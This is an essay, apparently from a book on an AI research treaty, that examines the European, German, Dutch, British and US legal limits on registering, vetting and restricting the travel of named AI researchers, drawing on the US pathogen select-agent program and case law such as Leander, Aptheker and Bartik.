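The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets separate conditions for sending personal data to a country outside the Union or an international organization. The European Commission has approved Swiss data protection law as adequate, but that approval does not cover an organization in Geneva that is immune from Swiss law. The inspectorate would need its own approval. The Commission first approved an international organization, the European Patent Organisation, only in 2025.

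Without an approval, the best method would be a binding agreement between public bodies that gives the researchers enforceable rights. The company would report to a German authority, which could replace names with codes before forwarding the file abroad under the agreement.

The GDPR makes an exception for transfers that are necessary for important reasons of public interest, but EU regulators say organizations should not use it for large, systematic transfers. A quarterly file on 400 people would be hard to justify under this exception. Signing a treaty would not settle the matter either, since the CJEU has already blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data.

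The inspectorate might also pass the file to Washington and Beijing, as the November draft from Scher and colleagues would require. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because its staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. A German authority that sent named researchers' files to Beijing would face the same objection, but could largely avoid it by sending headcounts instead.

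### The works council

If the Munich researchers have elected a works council, the company will have to negotiate with it too. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The courts read "designed" to include any technology that can be used this way. The Federal Labor Court has applied the rule even to an attendance list in Excel.

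If the company and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Until then the company may not use the system, and the council can ask a court to enforce this.

The council could not veto a duty that parliament had imposed, because its rights apply only where a statute leaves the employer a choice. If the law required the company to report researchers' names and projects every quarter, the council would still have a say over which software collected the data, who in the company could see it, and whether managers could use it in performance reviews. The council would have much more influence over the monitoring software that Scher proposes for work laptops if the law let the company choose the software.

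A works council would also have a say over logging what engineers type into internal models, which American technology control plans might require. In 2024 a Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT, largely because the staff used private accounts that the employer could not see. An employer that keeps the logs could not make that argument.

Works councils can protect AI researchers only where employees have elected them, and many technology companies have none. The law also excludes senior executives from this protection, and they may be the people inspectors most want to question.

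A works council cannot agree to less protection than the GDPR provides. The CJEU decided this in *MK v K GmbH* (2024), case C-65/23. The chairman of a works council had sued his employer, which was testing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and sent employees' data to its parent company in the United States. An agreement with the council allowed the company to send names, work contact details, start dates and a few similar facts. According to the chairman, it also sent his salary, tax number, nationality, marital status and private contact details. He argued that made-up data would have been enough for a test.

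The CJEU held that data use under a works agreement must meet all the GDPR's basic requirements, including necessity, and that courts must fully review whether it does. It accepted that employers and works councils usually know best what a workplace needs, but held that they may not weaken employees' protection in a compromise made for economic or practical reasons. The Munich company therefore could not trade a pay rise for the council's consent to a more detailed register. Any of the 400 researchers could ask a court to review whether the inspectorate needed her name.

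She might win only a small sum. In May 2025 the Federal Labor Court awarded the chairman €200 for losing control of his data, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. The same award to all 400 researchers would cost the company €80,000. Regulators' fines are the greater threat because they can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

### The national security exemption

The German government might try to avoid the GDPR by calling the register a national security measure. The regulation does not apply to activities outside EU law, such as national security, but the CJEU repeated in the Hesse case that courts must read this exception narrowly. The court held in two 2020 rulings on telephone and internet records, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, that EU law applies when a state orders companies to give data to its security services.

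The company's quarterly report would therefore almost certainly stay under the GDPR. The GDPR would not cover a file that Germany's domestic intelligence agency compiled by its own methods. Researchers named in such a file would have to rely on the German constitution and on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and has no blanket exemption for national security.

### Torsten Leander's file

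The leading case on secret files in job vetting is the European Court of Human Rights' *Leander v. Sweden* (1987). In August 1979, Torsten Leander, a carpenter, started a temporary job at a naval museum next to a restricted naval base in southern Sweden. The navy checked his name against a secret register kept by the police and rejected him. When his case reached the court, he still did not know what the register said about him. He had once belonged to the Swedish Communist Party and been active in a soldiers' union, and his only conviction was for arriving late at a military parade, for which he was fined ten kronor.

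The court agreed that storing and releasing the information, while refusing to let him answer it, interfered with his private life. But it ruled for Sweden, accepting that states need such registers to vet candidates for posts that matter for national security, and it gave Sweden wide discretion over how to run one. Secrecy alone did not make the system unlawful, because telling candidates what their files contained could defeat the purpose of the check.

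Sweden had listed twelve safeguards. The court gave most weight to outside supervision:

- Members of parliament, including some from the opposition, sat on the police board that decided whether to release information. Each could veto a release, and only the government could override the veto.
- The parliamentary ombudsman, the chancellor of justice and a parliamentary committee supervised the system.

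The court also noted that the published rules allowed checks only for sensitive posts and only on the person an employer intended to appoint, and barred the police from registering anyone merely for a political opinion.

These safeguards did not help Leander, a carpenter. In 1997, after he and his lawyer had gained access to his file, the Swedish government acknowledged that he had never been a security risk and paid him 400,000 kronor. Supervisors can stop a system from growing beyond its purpose, but they are poor at noticing errors in one person's file, and Leander could not point them out while his file was secret.

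The court has since become stricter. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v Sweden*, a 2006 case about the same police register, it held that even public information concerns private life once authorities systematically collect and store it. A government therefore could not defend a register of AI researchers by pointing out that most of the names already appear on published papers. The court also found that Sweden had no good reason to keep some old entries, including one about a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967, and that the people concerned had no effective remedy.

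*Leander* would help Germany defend a confidential register, but less than it first appears. The judges stressed that Leander lost access only to certain sensitive public posts and that the Convention does not guarantee anyone a public job, but the Munich researchers work for a private company. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the court ruled against a law that barred former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs for ten years. The Swedish police also checked people one at a time, when they applied for a post, whereas the treaty register would report on all 400 every quarter. Germany could copy the best Swedish safeguard by letting members of parliament from several parties veto the release of names to Geneva, but they would have no control over the file once it had left.

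### The Dutch bill to screen researchers

The Netherlands has come closer than most EU countries to vetting civilian researchers on a large scale. It announced a screening plan in 2022 and published a bill for consultation in April 2025. The bill covered everyone, whatever their origin, who would gain access to sensitive technology at a university or research institute, according to the technology magazine Computable. The fields included AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and microchips. Master's students would need screening as well as researchers, but company employees would not.

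The education ministry expected 8,000 screenings a year. In *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* ("Heavy burdens, an appearance of security", 2025), the Dutch universities replied that their sector alone might need several times as many. The bill listed broad areas of technology but gave no method for deciding which parts were risky. Research groups also share laboratories and equipment, so a university that could not separate sensitive work would have to screen whole departments.

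The ministry estimated that 37 institutions would spend €32 million at the start and €8.1 million a year afterward. That is about €1,000 in running costs per screening, excluding the government's own expenses. The universities thought the estimate was far too low. They also doubted that the screening agency could meet its four-week deadline during the summer admissions peak, and warned that hiring someone from abroad could take up to six months.

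The universities' privacy objections resemble those of the scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Officials might use criminal records and data on origin, politics and religion, but the bill did not make clear which agencies could use which data. A rejected researcher might get little explanation if the evidence came from an intelligence service. The universities also feared profiling by nationality and expected some research groups to avoid sensitive subjects altogether.

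They would have borne much of the cost, so they had an interest in making the bill look unworkable. But they did not oppose all screening, and admitted they lacked the powers and information to do it themselves. Their best argument was that the bill left gaps in coverage. Someone rejected by a Dutch university could join a university elsewhere in the EU and reach the same work through a joint project, or take a job at a Dutch company.

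The government largely conceded these practical points in June 2026. In *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, Education Minister Rianne Letschert concluded that broad screening was not feasible because it was not effective, practical or proportionate. Too few experts could judge which research was sensitive. Universities would also have had to publish a list of their designated units, which would have shown spies where to look. The governing coalition had wanted to screen only people from outside the EU, but the government had already found that this restriction would not hold up legally.

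The bill failed mainly because it was hard to decide whom to screen, not because of privacy. Letschert wrote that the data protection authority's advice gave confidence that the bill struck a good balance on personal data. An AI treaty would also have to settle whom to cover, though a register for one company with 400 researchers is far easier to define than one for every Dutch laboratory that works on AI.

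Letschert is now studying a narrower version. According to *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), an article in Radboud University's magazine Vox, it would cover fewer technologies and might leave out students. She also wants to avoid setting stricter rules for universities than for companies. The national academy of sciences and the main research funder welcomed the change but still saw risks of discrimination and of harm to academic freedom. Letschert hopes to report to parliament in spring 2027.

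One alternative is to make institutions run their own access checks. A study by the research institute RAND Europe found that universities and colleges lack enough expertise to screen people themselves (reported in Bergshoeff, *Kennisveiligheid*, 2026). As of late 2026, the Netherlands had no statutory screening of this kind.

### How British law differs

If the company were in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the government would face fewer legal limits on obtaining researchers' names. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it to add a list of "recognised legitimate interests," which includes national security. A company that needs to disclose names for a purpose on the list does not have to weigh that purpose against its employees' interests, as it would have to in Munich.

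The Act also lets a treaty listed by ministers serve as the basis for some uses of data for public tasks. The first treaty listed is an agreement with the United States on access to electronic evidence. Ministers could add an AI treaty after ratifying it. They can also specify by regulation when a transfer abroad counts as necessary for important reasons of public interest.

The national security exemption is wider as well. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can exempt a private company from most data protection duties, including those on notice, access and transfers, where national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence of this need, although anyone directly affected can challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

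British employees have no equivalent of the German works council's power over monitoring technology, and Britain has dropped the GDPR article on employment that the CJEU interpreted in the Hesse and K GmbH cases. But Britain is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so a researcher in London could argue that a register lacked the supervision Sweden had to show in *Leander*.

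## The United States register of people who handle dangerous pathogens

The United States already keeps a register of named researchers at private companies, universities and government laboratories. Since 2003, anyone who wants to handle anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or dozens of other dangerous germs and toxins has needed approval from the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program, and the FBI does the background checks.

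This register is a closer precedent for AI than security clearances or the background checks at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Nearly all the work is unclassified. The government funds much of it, but most of the researchers work for other employers, in laboratories the government does not own. The government monitors them mainly as a regulator.

### Plague by mail

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from having them, but he had passed off his home as a laboratory, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

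*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts how the case led Congress to act in 1996. Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, which required laboratories to register if they shipped or received a listed agent. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax bacteria, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not shipped or received any since April 1997 did not have to register.

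The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then barred certain people from possessing listed agents. A 2002 bioterrorism law made laboratories register every listed agent they held and submit the names of the people who needed access.

### How a researcher gets approval

The list of agents determines who needs approval. At the end of 2024 it included smallpox, bird flu, foot-and-mouth disease and ricin, along with several plant diseases. It excludes some weakened strains and any germs in their natural setting, so a homeowner with a plague-infected rat in the yard is not breaking the law.

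The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines access to include the ability to gain possession of a listed agent, so a technician who could open a freezer containing one needs approval even if they never work with it. Someone whose duties never give them access to an agent can enter with an approved escort.

The laboratory's "responsible official" submits the names of people with a legitimate need for access. Each of them sends the FBI a form and two fingerprint cards. The form asks about criminal history, illegal drugs, mental health history and dishonorable discharge from the armed forces, and immigrants must add their immigration status and country of birth. FBI analysts then search criminal, immigration and national security databases. This security risk assessment is mainly an electronic records check, much less extensive than a security clearance investigation. The CDC or the Department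 of Agriculture makes the final decision, and approval lasts three years. During that time, the FBI gets an automatic notice if the person is arrested and fingerprinted.

The PATRIOT Act bars anyone who:

- is a fugitive, or is under indictment for or has been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- uses illegal drugs;
- is in the country unlawfully;
- has a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces;
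- has ever been committed to a mental institution or "adjudicated as a mental defective";
- is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent resident of the United States.

The government can also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organization, or of working for a foreign power.

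Some of these rules are blunt. On its face, the law still bars a 50-year-old virologist if a court committed him to a psychiatric hospital when he was 19. It also bars an Iranian asylee until she gets a green card, although export law treats her like a citizen. A laboratory that turned her away would have a defense that SpaceX lacked, because this statute requires the exclusion.

### Refusals and appeals

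According to the latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), 8,902 people at 230 organizations had access approval at the end of 2024. That is less than twice the estimated technical staff of the top AI companies. Universities held 38% of the access approvals, federal laboratories 30% and companies 13%.

The program granted 4,210 new and renewed approvals during 2024 and refused 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one fell under the mental health rule. Nobody was refused for suspected terrorism or work for a foreign power. Refusals have ranged from 10 to 30 a year since 2015.

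The figures show that the register excludes very few applicants, but not why. The check may deter unsuitable people, employers may have already rejected them, or the check may find little.

Four people appealed in 2024, and all four lost. They may have lost only because the rules are clear, since a conviction is easy to verify. An appeal would be harder for someone who lost access because of an intelligence agency's suspicions. Under the U.S. Code, that person can go to court, but the judge may consider sensitive documents that the person never sees. Because Congress has authorized this secret evidence, *Greene v. McElroy* would not help, and they would have to argue that the Constitution forbids it.

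### The argument over stricter checks

The best argument for looking beyond databases also comes from the anthrax letters case. In 2008 the Justice Department was preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, when he killed himself. Ivins had no criminal conviction that a database check could have found. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known about it. He was never tried, and a separate scientific panel found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

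After Ivins's death, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of mostly life scientists, whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a national personnel reliability program. Nuclear and chemical weapons laboratories already ran such programs, which included background investigations, psychological and drug tests, medical reviews, polygraphs, credit checks and continuous monitoring by supervisors and colleagues.

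NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national personnel reliability program. The board listed desirable traits, including emotional stability, sound judgment and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. It found little evidence that the usual tests could identify someone who would misuse a pathogen. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but they are poor at detecting malicious intent. An employer would learn little from credit checks when the staff ranged from graduate students to tenured professors. A security clearance would take months, and nobody had an objective way to turn debts, affairs or foreign contacts into a measure of risk.

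The board also thought a national program could do more harm than the threat it addressed. Talented young scientists with other options might avoid the field, and research might move abroad, leaving the country with fewer vaccines and treatments. Isolating researchers from their colleagues might also make an insider attack more likely. The board preferred better database checks, laboratory heads who knew their staff well, and procedures that let people report a worrying colleague or step back from dangerous work without punishment.

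The board's argument about prediction is convincing, because weak tests such as the polygraph would mostly flag innocent people. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that the culprits in several major espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. The board's confidence that the insider threat was "quite small based on history" is less reassuring, because that history included the anthrax letters, and a single attack with a contagious disease could be far worse. Nobody had briefed the board on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, the most relevant case it could have studied. Many of its members also came from universities that would have had to run the program.

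As a compromise, President Barack Obama ordered officials in 2010 to divide the list into tiers, after the board had complained that the same rules applied to agents that differed greatly in danger. Since 2013, laboratories with the most dangerous "Tier 1" agents, which include anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox, have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterward. Each laboratory designs its own assessments, so one may accept a person whom another rejects. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 organizations held Tier 1 agents.

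### Papers per million dollars

In 2010, Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether the laws of 2001 and 2002 had harmed research. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium not on the list, as a control. They examined how many papers appeared, how many authors entered and left each field, who worked with whom, and how many papers each million dollars of American research funding produced.

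By most measures, the two fields grew: more papers appeared, new authors arrived, and more organizations worked together. Work did not concentrate in a few large institutions that controlled access, although the researchers had expected it to. They found that authors came and went faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

The most striking change was in cost. The averages, which Morse reports, are as follows:

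| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 |

An anthrax paper therefore cost nearly six times as much after 2002, and an Ebola paper more than twice as much. But papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also cost about one and a half times as much, which the laws cannot explain. Adjusted for that rise, an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much.

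A surge in funding may also have contributed to the rest. Federal spending on civilian biodefense research rose from tens of millions of dollars in 2001 to well over a billion by 2003. Some of that money paid for new laboratories, and some went to newcomers who needed time to learn the work. Developing a vaccine also costs more per paper than basic research. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge, so using it as a control cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money. The surge could also explain the higher turnover, if scientists tried the field for one grant and then left.

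The results on foreign collaboration are mixed. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says the laws inhibited international work. The published results support this only for part of the anthrax research. Joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax studies that did not require live, dangerous bacteria, where the access rules should have mattered least. That decline could be a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work because they fear investigation or penalty. Publication counts cannot confirm this because they don't record motives, and surveys of scientists' fears don't measure how many papers were lost.

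Interviews show more clearly where the money went. Researchers told Casman that they had diverted funds to cameras, guards and walls, and some said paperwork made their work take twice as long. They had to record precise volumes even when moving samples between containers in the same laboratory. Scientists have an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but these complaints are specific. Most concern the control of materials, so a register of AI researchers would not by itself bring similar expenses and delays.

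Stricter vetting can also cause long delays. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that in 1998 she got access to its highest-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months of background, psychological and medical checks before they could start training in a lower-security laboratory. The Army's rules went beyond the national ones and resembled the program that the advisory board had rejected a year earlier. An AI engineer with offers from several companies could choose between them based on a wait that long.

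Later evidence is mostly indirect. At the end of 2012 the register covered more than 13,000 people and, by Morse's count, over 400 facilities. By the end of 2024 the number of people had fallen by about a third. The three organizations that withdrew in 2024 told the program that they no longer needed the agents. The long decline might reflect the burden of the rules, changes in funding, or laboratories giving fewer people access. Security officials would consider the last of these a success.

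### A freezer and a training method

Officials can run this register because a listed pathogen is a physical object in a known place. They can inspect the freezer that holds it, compare the contents with the inventory and ask who has the key. A scientist who moves to a laboratory without listed pathogens no longer needs to be on the register.

The pathogen register restricts access to pathogens but does not restrict knowledge about them. If the program refuses someone access to anthrax bacteria, that person can still read, teach and publish about anthrax. Article IX would also cover former AI researchers, because an engineer who leaves a frontier AI company still knows how it trains its models.

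Model weights are the part of AI that most resembles a pathogen. They are a file in a known place, and a company can find out who can copy them. The program's definition of access would transfer well because it covers anyone who could gain possession, whatever their job title. A register could still be useful even though weights are easy to copy. The advisory board pointed out that bacteria can multiply from a tiny sample, which makes them much harder to count than nuclear material, yet the program still controls who has access to them.

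A ban on AI research would be more like the program's rule on restricted experiments. Scientists need approval before they make certain listed agents resistant to drugs, for example, or combine genes from the two viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19. In 2024 the program received two such requests and approved both. But the rule covers a few precisely described experiments, and an inspector could find their products in a laboratory, whereas a better training algorithm may exist only as a few lines of code or in a researcher's memory.

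Advances in biology are starting to make the list incomplete. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) notes that the rules cover whole viral genomes made from synthetic DNA or RNA but not shorter dangerous sequences. A person could therefore work with pieces of a listed virus without appearing on the register. Regulators could add the shorter sequences, but they would then have to decide which fragments were dangerous and register many more people. A list of restricted AI techniques would present the same difficulty from the start.

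## Court rulings on travel bans and travel records

Scientists on the pathogen register can travel abroad without permission from the program that runs it. Some AI proposals would give researchers less freedom. Under the book's version of Article IX, their "whereabouts" would be monitored, and Harack and colleagues list travel restrictions among the possible controls on personnel.

Governments can justify recording travel more easily than banning it. American courts have let the State Department take a passport from someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security, but they struck down a ban on a whole group. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly rejected travel bans imposed on people simply because they know secrets. The EU collects data on air passengers who enter or leave it, within limits set by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

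### Linus Pauling's passport

In January 1952 Linus Pauling, a chemist at Caltech, applied for a passport to attend a meeting in England on the structure of proteins. The Royal Society was organizing the meeting to help settle a dispute about the alpha helix, a coil formed by protein chains that Pauling had discovered. According to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*, the State Department replied that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States."

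Pauling had opposed loyalty oaths and the hydrogen bomb. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled officials telling him that his anti-communist statements had not been strong enough. A few months before the refusal, Soviet chemists had attacked his theory of chemical bonds as hostile to Marxism.

On his fourth try, Pauling got a limited passport, and he spent six weeks in France and England that summer. The State Department later blocked another trip by delaying its decision. Pauling had promised to attend the Indian Science Congress, which opened on January 2, 1954. In a 1954 statement held by Oregon State University, he wrote that officials told him on December 31 that they would take no action before January 4, so he withdrew his application. The department refused him again in July and on October 1. It relented after he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that month.

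The harm to science is easy to exaggerate. Pauling was in England in the summer of 1952, months before he worked out his mistaken triple helix, and could have asked to see Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs then. Popular accounts still sometimes blame that year's refusal for his failure to find the structure of DNA, on the theory that he would have seen the photographs in London. He certainly missed a discussion of his own work and a congress in India, and officials never had to defend either decision in court.

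### Kent, Dayton and Aptheker

The painter Rockwell Kent took the State Department to court after it refused him a passport to visit England and attend a peace meeting in Helsinki. Officials considered him a communist and would not reconsider until he stated under oath whether he had ever belonged to the party. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four. Justice William Douglas wrote that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects. He quoted a legal scholar's list of reasons for going abroad, which noted that scientists "gain greatly from consultations with colleagues in other countries."

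Douglas found that Congress had not authorized the government to refuse passports to communists, so he did not decide whether the Constitution allows it. When Congress passed the passport law in 1926, officials had mostly refused passports to people whose citizenship or allegiance was in doubt, or who were breaking the law. A year after Douglas's opinion, Warren similarly asked in *Greene v. McElroy* whether Congress had authorized the government's policy.

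In a companion case, *Dayton v. Dulles* (1958), the physicist Weldon Dayton had applied for a passport in March 1954 to take up a research post at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay. The State Department's case against him was largely about people he knew. Alfred Sarant, his neighbor in Ithaca, New York, was a suspected member of the Rosenberg spy ring. After the FBI questioned Sarant, he went to Mexico with Dayton's wife. Officials also believed that Dayton had visited a New York building where the ring microfilmed secret documents, which he denied. They relied partly on a confidential file that he could not examine.

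Dayton won on the same ground as Kent, and the Court did not decide whether the secret file had made his hearing unfair. He had waited more than four years for the ruling, longer than most research posts stay open.

Congress had already passed a more explicit law, the Subversive Activities Control Act of 1950, which made it a crime for members of a communist organization to apply for a passport once the government had ordered the organization to register. After such an order against the Communist Party, the State Department revoked the passports of the historian Herbert Aptheker and other party officials.

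The Supreme Court struck down this part of the act 6–3 in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964). Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote in the main opinion that it covered members who did not know the party's aims and ignored how active a member was. It also ignored the purpose of the trip, so a member who applied for a passport to visit a sick relative would commit a crime. Goldberg added that Congress had "less drastic" ways to protect national security. The government argued that members could travel again if they left the party, but Goldberg replied that the Constitution also protected their membership.

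A law that barred every researcher at the frontier AI companies from traveling abroad would share most of these defects, since it would block an engineer's honeymoon in Portugal as well as a meeting with a foreign laboratory. But *Aptheker* relied partly on freedom of association, and a job has weaker protection than membership in a political party. The government could tell an engineer who wanted to travel to resign, but Article IX also covers former employees, who have already left.

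### Philip Agee and "serious damage"

Philip Agee worked for the CIA from 1957 to 1968. In 1974 he announced a campaign to expose its officers and drive them out of the countries where they operated. He publicly identified hundreds of people as CIA staff, and gunmen later attacked some of the people he or his collaborators had named. In December 1979 the secretary of state revoked his passport under a rule covering citizens whose activities abroad cause or are likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy.

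In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold the revocation of Agee's passport. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the freedom to travel abroad is subordinate to national security and foreign policy, unlike the almost unqualified right to travel between American states. He also required much less evidence than Douglas had that Congress had authorized the State Department's action. The passport statute did not mention revocation, but the department had openly claimed the power for decades and Congress had not intervened.

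The department had rarely used this power. The appeals court counted one other revocation under the rule, and five earlier refusals that even arguably concerned security or foreign policy. Burger replied that the department did not lose the power by seldom needing it. Justice Harry Blackmun, who joined the majority, thought the Court was cutting back *Kent* without saying so.

The government revoked Agee's passport before giving him a statement of reasons and offering him a hearing in West Germany on five days' notice. Burger held that the Constitution required no more than this, and added in a footnote that he was not deciding whether it required these procedures at all.

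The ruling is narrower than some of this language suggests. Agee had conceded, for purposes of the lawsuit, that he was causing serious damage, so the Court did not have to test the government's evidence. Burger also distinguished Agee's conduct from Kent's beliefs. Travel was central to that conduct because Agee went from country to country using his old diplomatic contacts to find CIA staff.

An AI researcher who announced a plan to build a banned system in a country outside the treaty would resemble Agee. The State Department could probably revoke that person's passport without a new law, because its rules still contain the "serious damage" standard. Under a 1978 statute, citizens generally may not leave the United States without a valid passport, even in peacetime. A researcher who only knows how to train a frontier model has done nothing comparable, and a government that revoked 5,000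 passports for that knowledge would have to explain why *Aptheker* did not apply.

The State Department also cannot easily forbid trips to one country. In 1978, Congress amended the passport law to bar such restrictions on passports unless they are authorized by law, except in cases of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travelers. A ban on AI researchers traveling to China would probably need its own statute.

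Passport rules do not cover the many AI researchers who are not American citizens, but the government has also stopped foreign scientists from leaving. In 1950 it barred Qian Xuesen, a Caltech rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, from returning to China. He had applied for American citizenship the year before, but officials had since accused him of being a communist. They let him leave in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile program. Federal regulations still allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy might use that person's scientific knowledge against American defenses.

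### Two Russians who knew state secrets

Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds most European countries, provides that everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary for aims such as national security. Britain never ratified the protocol, so a Google DeepMind researcher in London could not rely on it. Britain and the United States have both ratified a UN covenant that protects the same right, but people cannot enforce the covenant directly in either country's courts.

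The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Arkadiy Bartik started working in 1977 for Raduga, a state company that developed rockets and space equipment, and signed several promises to keep its secrets. He resigned in August 1996. A few months later his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill, and Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need for travel abroad. Officials refused to issue one until 2001 because he had known top-secret information. A Moscow court upheld the refusal after a Raduga security manager testified that the information was still secret.

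The European judges ruled unanimously for Bartik. They accepted that protecting secrets was a legitimate aim, but found that Russia had not explained how keeping him at home protected them. The Soviet government had censored letters, restricted contact with foreigners and banned travel, which together left few ways to pass on a secret. By 1997 Russians could write to foreigners or meet them freely, so a person who wanted to betray a secret could do it without leaving Russia. The ban also applied regardless of why Bartik wanted to travel or for how long. The Russian courts had considered only whether the information was still sensitive, not whether a milder measure would be enough.

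The ban had expired long before this ruling. Bartik got his passport in October 2001 and moved to the United States. The court awarded him €3,000 for his distress.

Russia argued that the next case was different because the applicant had consented. Sergey Soltysyak, a military officer at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, had signed a contract that allowed for a travel ban after he left the service. The government said he had received a 20% pay rise in return. When he retired in 2004, officials refused him a passport, although he had relatives in Latvia. Russia also argued that foreign agents or terrorists might obtain military secrets if he went abroad.

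In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the court held that neither Soltysyak's signature nor his military status made the ban any more useful. It dismissed the danger of kidnapping as "mere conjecture" because nobody had assessed the risk to him in particular. By then Russia was the only member of the Council of Europe, the body behind the Convention, that still restricted private trips abroad by people who had known state secrets. The court therefore expected a particularly compelling justification and found none. It ruled against the same ban again in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018).

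A frontier AI company might offer its researchers more money in return for limits on their travel. If a government had required those limits, the signed contracts alone would not be enough to justify them before the European Court of Human Rights.

### What a lawful ban would need

These judgments leave room for some restrictions. The Convention's institutions had earlier accepted travel limits on people who failed to do military service, for instance. To be upheld, a ban on an AI researcher would need a clear basis in law, evidence about that person and that journey, and an end date. The government would also have to explain why it could not rely on a security briefing, advance notice of the trip or a rule that work laptops stay at home. A judge would need the power to examine all of this, not just confirm that the person was on a list.

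A state enforcing a treaty that bans AI research could argue that it needs to stop people from working in foreign laboratories, since a researcher who emigrates contributes years of labor as well as whatever secrets they remember. Russia lacked this argument because it wanted to stop Bartik from passing on information, which he could have done by letter without leaving the country. The European judges noted that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine still temporarily restricted permanent emigration by people who had known state secrets, but did not rule on those laws.

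One weakness of the argument is that much AI research needs only a laptop and a connection to a distant data center. If a researcher in Munich can work for a foreign laboratory from home, keeping her in Germany accomplishes little. A travel ban would accomplish more against a rocket engineer, who has to work on site with the hardware.

Germany could also punish its citizens for banned research wherever they carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to do this for chemical weapons offenses. Such a law restricts travel much less than an exit ban, but it is hard to enforce against someone who settles in a country that refuses to extradite them. To justify an exit ban, a government would have to show a realistic danger that the person would do this.

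### Moving from Munich to Paris

An EU member state has even less power to keep its researchers from taking jobs in another member state. EU law gives citizens of member states the right to work in any other member state, and they can invoke this right against their own country. In *Bosman* (1995), a Belgian footballer wanted to join a French club after his contract expired, but the sport's rules required the new club to pay his old one a transfer fee. The CJEU held that rules that deter people from leaving their own country for work restrict free movement, even if they treat all nationalities alike.

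The CJEU applied similar reasoning to an exit ban in *Jipa* (2008). Belgium had sent Gheorghe Jipa back to Romania because he was living in Belgium illegally, and the Romanian authorities wanted to bar him from returning for up to three years. The court held that they could do so only if his own conduct posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and if the ban was proportionate. Under a 2004 directive, a government cannot base such a ban on a general wish to deter others.

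Germany therefore could not bar all 400 researchers at the Munich company from taking jobs in Paris. It would have to show that a particular researcher was a threat, and her expertise alone would not be enough. Researchers from China or India have much weaker rights to work in Paris, but Protocol No. 4 would still protect their freedom to leave Germany.

If France has also joined the treaty, French inspectors can monitor the researcher in Paris, and Germany has little reason to stop her from going. If France has not joined, she can take a train to Paris and continue work that German law prohibits. The Dutch universities found the same gap in their government's screening bill. If only some EU member states adopted a research ban, they would lose researchers to the others. The ban would be much easier to enforce if the whole EU joined.

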